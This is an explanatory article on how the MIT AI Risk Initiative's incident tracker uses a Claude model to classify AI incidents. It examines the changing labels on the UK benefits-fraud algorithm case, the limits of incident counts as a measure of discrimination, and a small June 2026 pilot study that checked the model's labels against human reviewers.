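1. The model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, read all the reports on an incident, summarized them and listed the harms they described.
2. In the same request, it picked a domain, a subdomain and the three causal labels.
3. In a separate request, it scored the severity of each kind of harm.

The request for severity scores contained only a structured list of harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the articles contributed to wrong scores. The subdomain label has no such safeguard, so the word "discriminatory" in a headline could push the model toward 1.1 regardless of the facts.

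The tool stores a short justification for every label so people can trace mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits Arcola AI with building and running the current pipeline.

Severity scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They covered ten categories of harm in 2025 and now cover 13. One of the original ten is "differential treatment", which the model scores separately from the subdomain. This separate score partly makes up for the rule that each incident gets only one subdomain label. If the model files an incident involving a biased surveillance system under 4.1, the incident isn't counted under 1.1 but can still score high on differential treatment. Users can filter the tracker's charts by the severity of a single kind of harm.

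### Incident 189: fraud checks on disabled people

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, used an algorithm to look for fraud. The algorithm allegedly targeted disabled people disproportionately. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 189* collects six news reports on the case from 2021 and 2022. In several, campaigners demand that the department explain how the algorithm works.

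The model's labels for this incident have changed:

| | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups |
| Entity | Human | AI |
| Intent | Intentional | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |

A November 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database has the same six reports, so new evidence doesn't explain the change. A different model or new instructions might explain it, or the model may have produced a different answer on a second run.

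The facts in the record point to several subdomains:

- **1.1, unfair discrimination:** Disabled people reported a high number of stressful checks. That is unequal treatment linked to a sensitive characteristic, with a bad outcome for the people checked.
- **1.3, unequal performance:** This would fit if the algorithm wrongly flagged disabled claimants more often than others. The complaints hint at that, but the record's description has no error rates, and outsiders could hardly calculate them for a secret algorithm.
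- **2.1, privacy:** One report, from Vice, describes the government monitoring claimants' social media and gathering data from airlines and PayPal. The title of 2.1 includes "obtaining" sensitive information.
- **4.1, surveillance:** The Vice report also mentions covert physical surveillance. But 4.1 covers malicious surveillance that aims to manipulate politics, opinion or behavior, and catching benefit fraud is a different aim.
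- **7.4, lack of transparency:** The department never fully explained its system, which made it harder to hold anyone accountable. The obstacle seems to have been the department's secrecy, though, more than any technical difficulty in explaining the algorithm.

The old label, 1.1, seems better than the new one. Five of the six reports are mainly about the treatment of disabled people, and applying 1.1 doesn't require knowing how accurate the algorithm was. Still, 1.3 is reasonable, and a reader who had only the Vice report would probably choose privacy.

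The causal labels are debatable too. The department chose to use the algorithm and the algorithm picked the claimants, so either "human" or "AI" is defensible. "Intentional" is harder to justify. The department meant to check people for fraud, but the record's description doesn't suggest that it meant to target disabled people, so the label makes sense only if the outcome is the checks themselves and not the disparity. The earlier combination, human and intentional, is also very rare among the repository's own entries under 1.1.

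### How many incidents fall under 1.1?

The AI Incident Database publishes some of the model's labels on its own site. In July 2026 its *MIT* page listed 115 incidents under subdomain 1.1. Only lack of capability or robustness (7.3), with 253, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (4.3), with 193, had more. The 115 were 12% of the 988 labeled incidents and just over half of the 219 in Domain 1.

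The tracker covers more incidents than that page, with 1,366 in March 2026 (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026) and about 1,600 by November. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that none of the taxonomies on the AIID's site covers the full database. The 12% therefore applies only to the 988 incidents.

The best published breakdown of the tracker's data is in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), which uses an export from 10 June 2026 to test a statistical measure of harm. The paper gives totals for domains but not for subdomain 1.1.

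| | AIID site, July 2026 | Tracker export, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled incidents | 988 | 1,498 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 (29%) | 567 (38%) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 (26%) | 314 (21%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 (22%) | 243 (16%) |
| Subdomain 1.1 | 115 (12%) | No figure |

If 1.1 still made up about half of its domain in the export, it would have had around 120 incidents, or 8% of the total. This is a rough guess because the model may have relabelled incidents in the meantime, as it did with incident 189.

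The tracker export has 510 more incidents than the AIID's page. It has 284 more under malicious actors and 24 more under discrimination and toxicity. If both sets label their shared incidents the same way, more than half of the extra incidents involve misuse and about one in 20 involves discrimination or toxic content.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, the share of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (1.1) within Domain 1 has fallen since 2020, while the share of toxic content (1.2) has risen. The yearly numbers are in an interactive chart rather than in the text.

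### Why the counts do not measure discrimination

The share of incidents classified under 1.1 can fall even if discrimination doesn't. Suppose the AIID gains 20 discrimination incidents every year. If a wave of scams raises the total number of new incidents from 100 one year to 200 the next, the share of discrimination drops from 20% to 10%.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an earlier snapshot of the tracker, the malicious actors domain accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Most incidents in that domain were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

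But discrimination reports decreased in 2025, according to Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article that uses the tracker's data, and a growing total cannot explain that drop. Perhaps AI systems discriminated less that year. Journalists may also have turned their attention to deepfakes. And the figures for a recent year aren't final, because the AIID's editors keep adding older cases. Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that the 108 incidents they added between November 2025 and January 2026 included one from 2020.

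Discrimination is also harder to notice than fraud. People who lose their savings to a deepfake usually find out, but a rejected job applicant may never learn why they were rejected, or even that software made the decision. One rejection also can't show whether the software rejects one group more often than another. In the benefits case, a Manchester group took action after disabled people reported many stressful checks. Without a group to compare their experiences, each of them might have blamed the checks on bad luck. Because a single picture of a male doctor isn't newsworthy, stereotyped portrayals are perhaps even less likely to be recorded as incidents.

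*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents from three databases with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not previously disclosed discrimination by AI as a risk. The company disclosed this risk by its next filing in only one of those cases.

Even when an incident reaches the news, whether it is recorded depends on where editors look. According to a roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026), an editor had been searching news sources in southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. Such a search can raise a region's count without any change in how AI systems behave there.

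*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Mylius and Slattery, argues that a raw incident count mixes how likely people are to report a harm, how widely they use the technology, and how often each use causes harm. It adds that databases built from news tend to miss chronic, diffuse harms. A hiring tool that quietly rejects slightly too many people from one group would cause this kind of harm.

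Their main example, on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, suggests how large the gap can be. They found 12 matching incidents in the AIID for 2025. From company data and surveys, they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in the United States that year. The estimate is rough, partly because they assumed that other chatbots respond as ChatGPT does, but even a hundredth of it would far exceed the incident count.

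A similar estimate for hiring would require data on how many applicants AI tools screen and how many they unfairly reject. Mengesha and colleagues write that for most kinds of AI harm, data on how much people use the systems either don't exist or aren't public.

Incidents also vary widely in how many people they affect. The benefits algorithm counts as one incident however many claimants it flagged, and so does a scam with a single victim. The number of entries under 1.1 therefore doesn't measure how many people were harmed, even in the reported cases.

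### The pilot study of June 2026

The counts also depend on whether the model picks the right label. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of this. The team chose ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven domains and an extra one from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately, with the same instructions as the model and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels.

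The team compared eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, against those final labels. For subdomains it counted only exact matches, so a model got no credit for choosing 1.3 when the reviewers had chosen 1.1. The benchmark was how often the two reviewers had agreed before their discussion. The models that fell short on subdomains did so by about one incident, which the team rightly considers too small a difference to mean much.

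Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall. After the team rewrote the instructions for assigning risk levels under the EU AI Act, it matched or exceeded the human standard on all five classification tasks, including the one for subdomains. Since the rewrite concerned the EU risk levels, the improvement on subdomains was probably a side effect or chance. The test used ten incidents, so one changed answer is enough to produce such an improvement.

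With only ten incidents, the agreement rates are very uncertain. A model that matched the reviewers on seven of them could plausibly have a true agreement rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The team also tuned the new instructions on the same ten incidents, which tends to make results look better than they would on new incidents.

The human standard is also easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose the two reviewers agreed on seven of ten incidents, and the final label for the other three sometimes followed one reviewer and sometimes the other. The reviewers would agree with each other 70% of the time, but on average they would match the final labels about 85% of the time. A model that matched the final labels 70% of the time would meet the standard but do worse than a typical reviewer.

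The pilot provides almost no evidence about 1.1 in particular. Only two of the ten incidents came from the discrimination and toxicity domain, which also includes toxic content and unequal performance. A model could have done well in the pilot and still regularly confuse 1.1 with 1.3, the two labels that incident 189 has had.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, averaged over the five tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, did so 69% of the time. Consistency makes trends easier to trust because fewer labels change at random, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

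The differential treatment scores warrant more caution than the subdomain labels. The two reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mylius had found in 2025 that about 20% of incidents might have a severity score one or two points away from the one a human would give.

Better evidence that language models can apply the 24 subdomains comes from outside the project. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, classify 9,001 incidents. On a sample of 100, its chance-corrected agreement with a human coder was 0.92 across all the labels they used, not just subdomains. On subdomains alone, its agreement with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 0.88 to 0.90. However, two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes, and these results don't validate the labels from the tracker's own pipeline.

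The repository's own coding can't serve as a human benchmark because it has no figure for agreement between coders. Some disagreement may be unavoidable, as Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. They also list as an open problem whether categories designed for possible risks can be adapted to past events.

### What the team has done since

Because the sample was small, the team planned a larger study, with some incidents held back to test the final version. It also planned to reclassify the whole database with a better model and the new instructions. It suggested scoring how relevant every category is to an incident instead of forcing the model to choose one.

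The larger study had not appeared by November 2026, and the tracker's pages were then inconsistent about validation. On one page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative wrote that the model matches expert consensus about as well as two experts match each other, and that an article was "forthcoming". On the home page, *How is AI harming us?*, it still wrote that nobody had completed a systematic validation study. The first statement may be based on the pilot.

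The reclassification seems to have at least begun, judging by the new label on incident 189 and the totals for the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk class held 35% of roughly 1,200 incidents in the earlier snapshot and 26% of about 1,600 in the Initiative's November 2026 overview, which is around 420 incidents both times. The pipeline probably moved many older incidents out of the class, since otherwise almost none of the 400 or so new ones were high-risk.

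Relevance scores would suit a case like incident 189, which could score high on subdomains 1.1 and 1.3 and somewhat lower on privacy. In December 2026, its record still listed only one subdomain.
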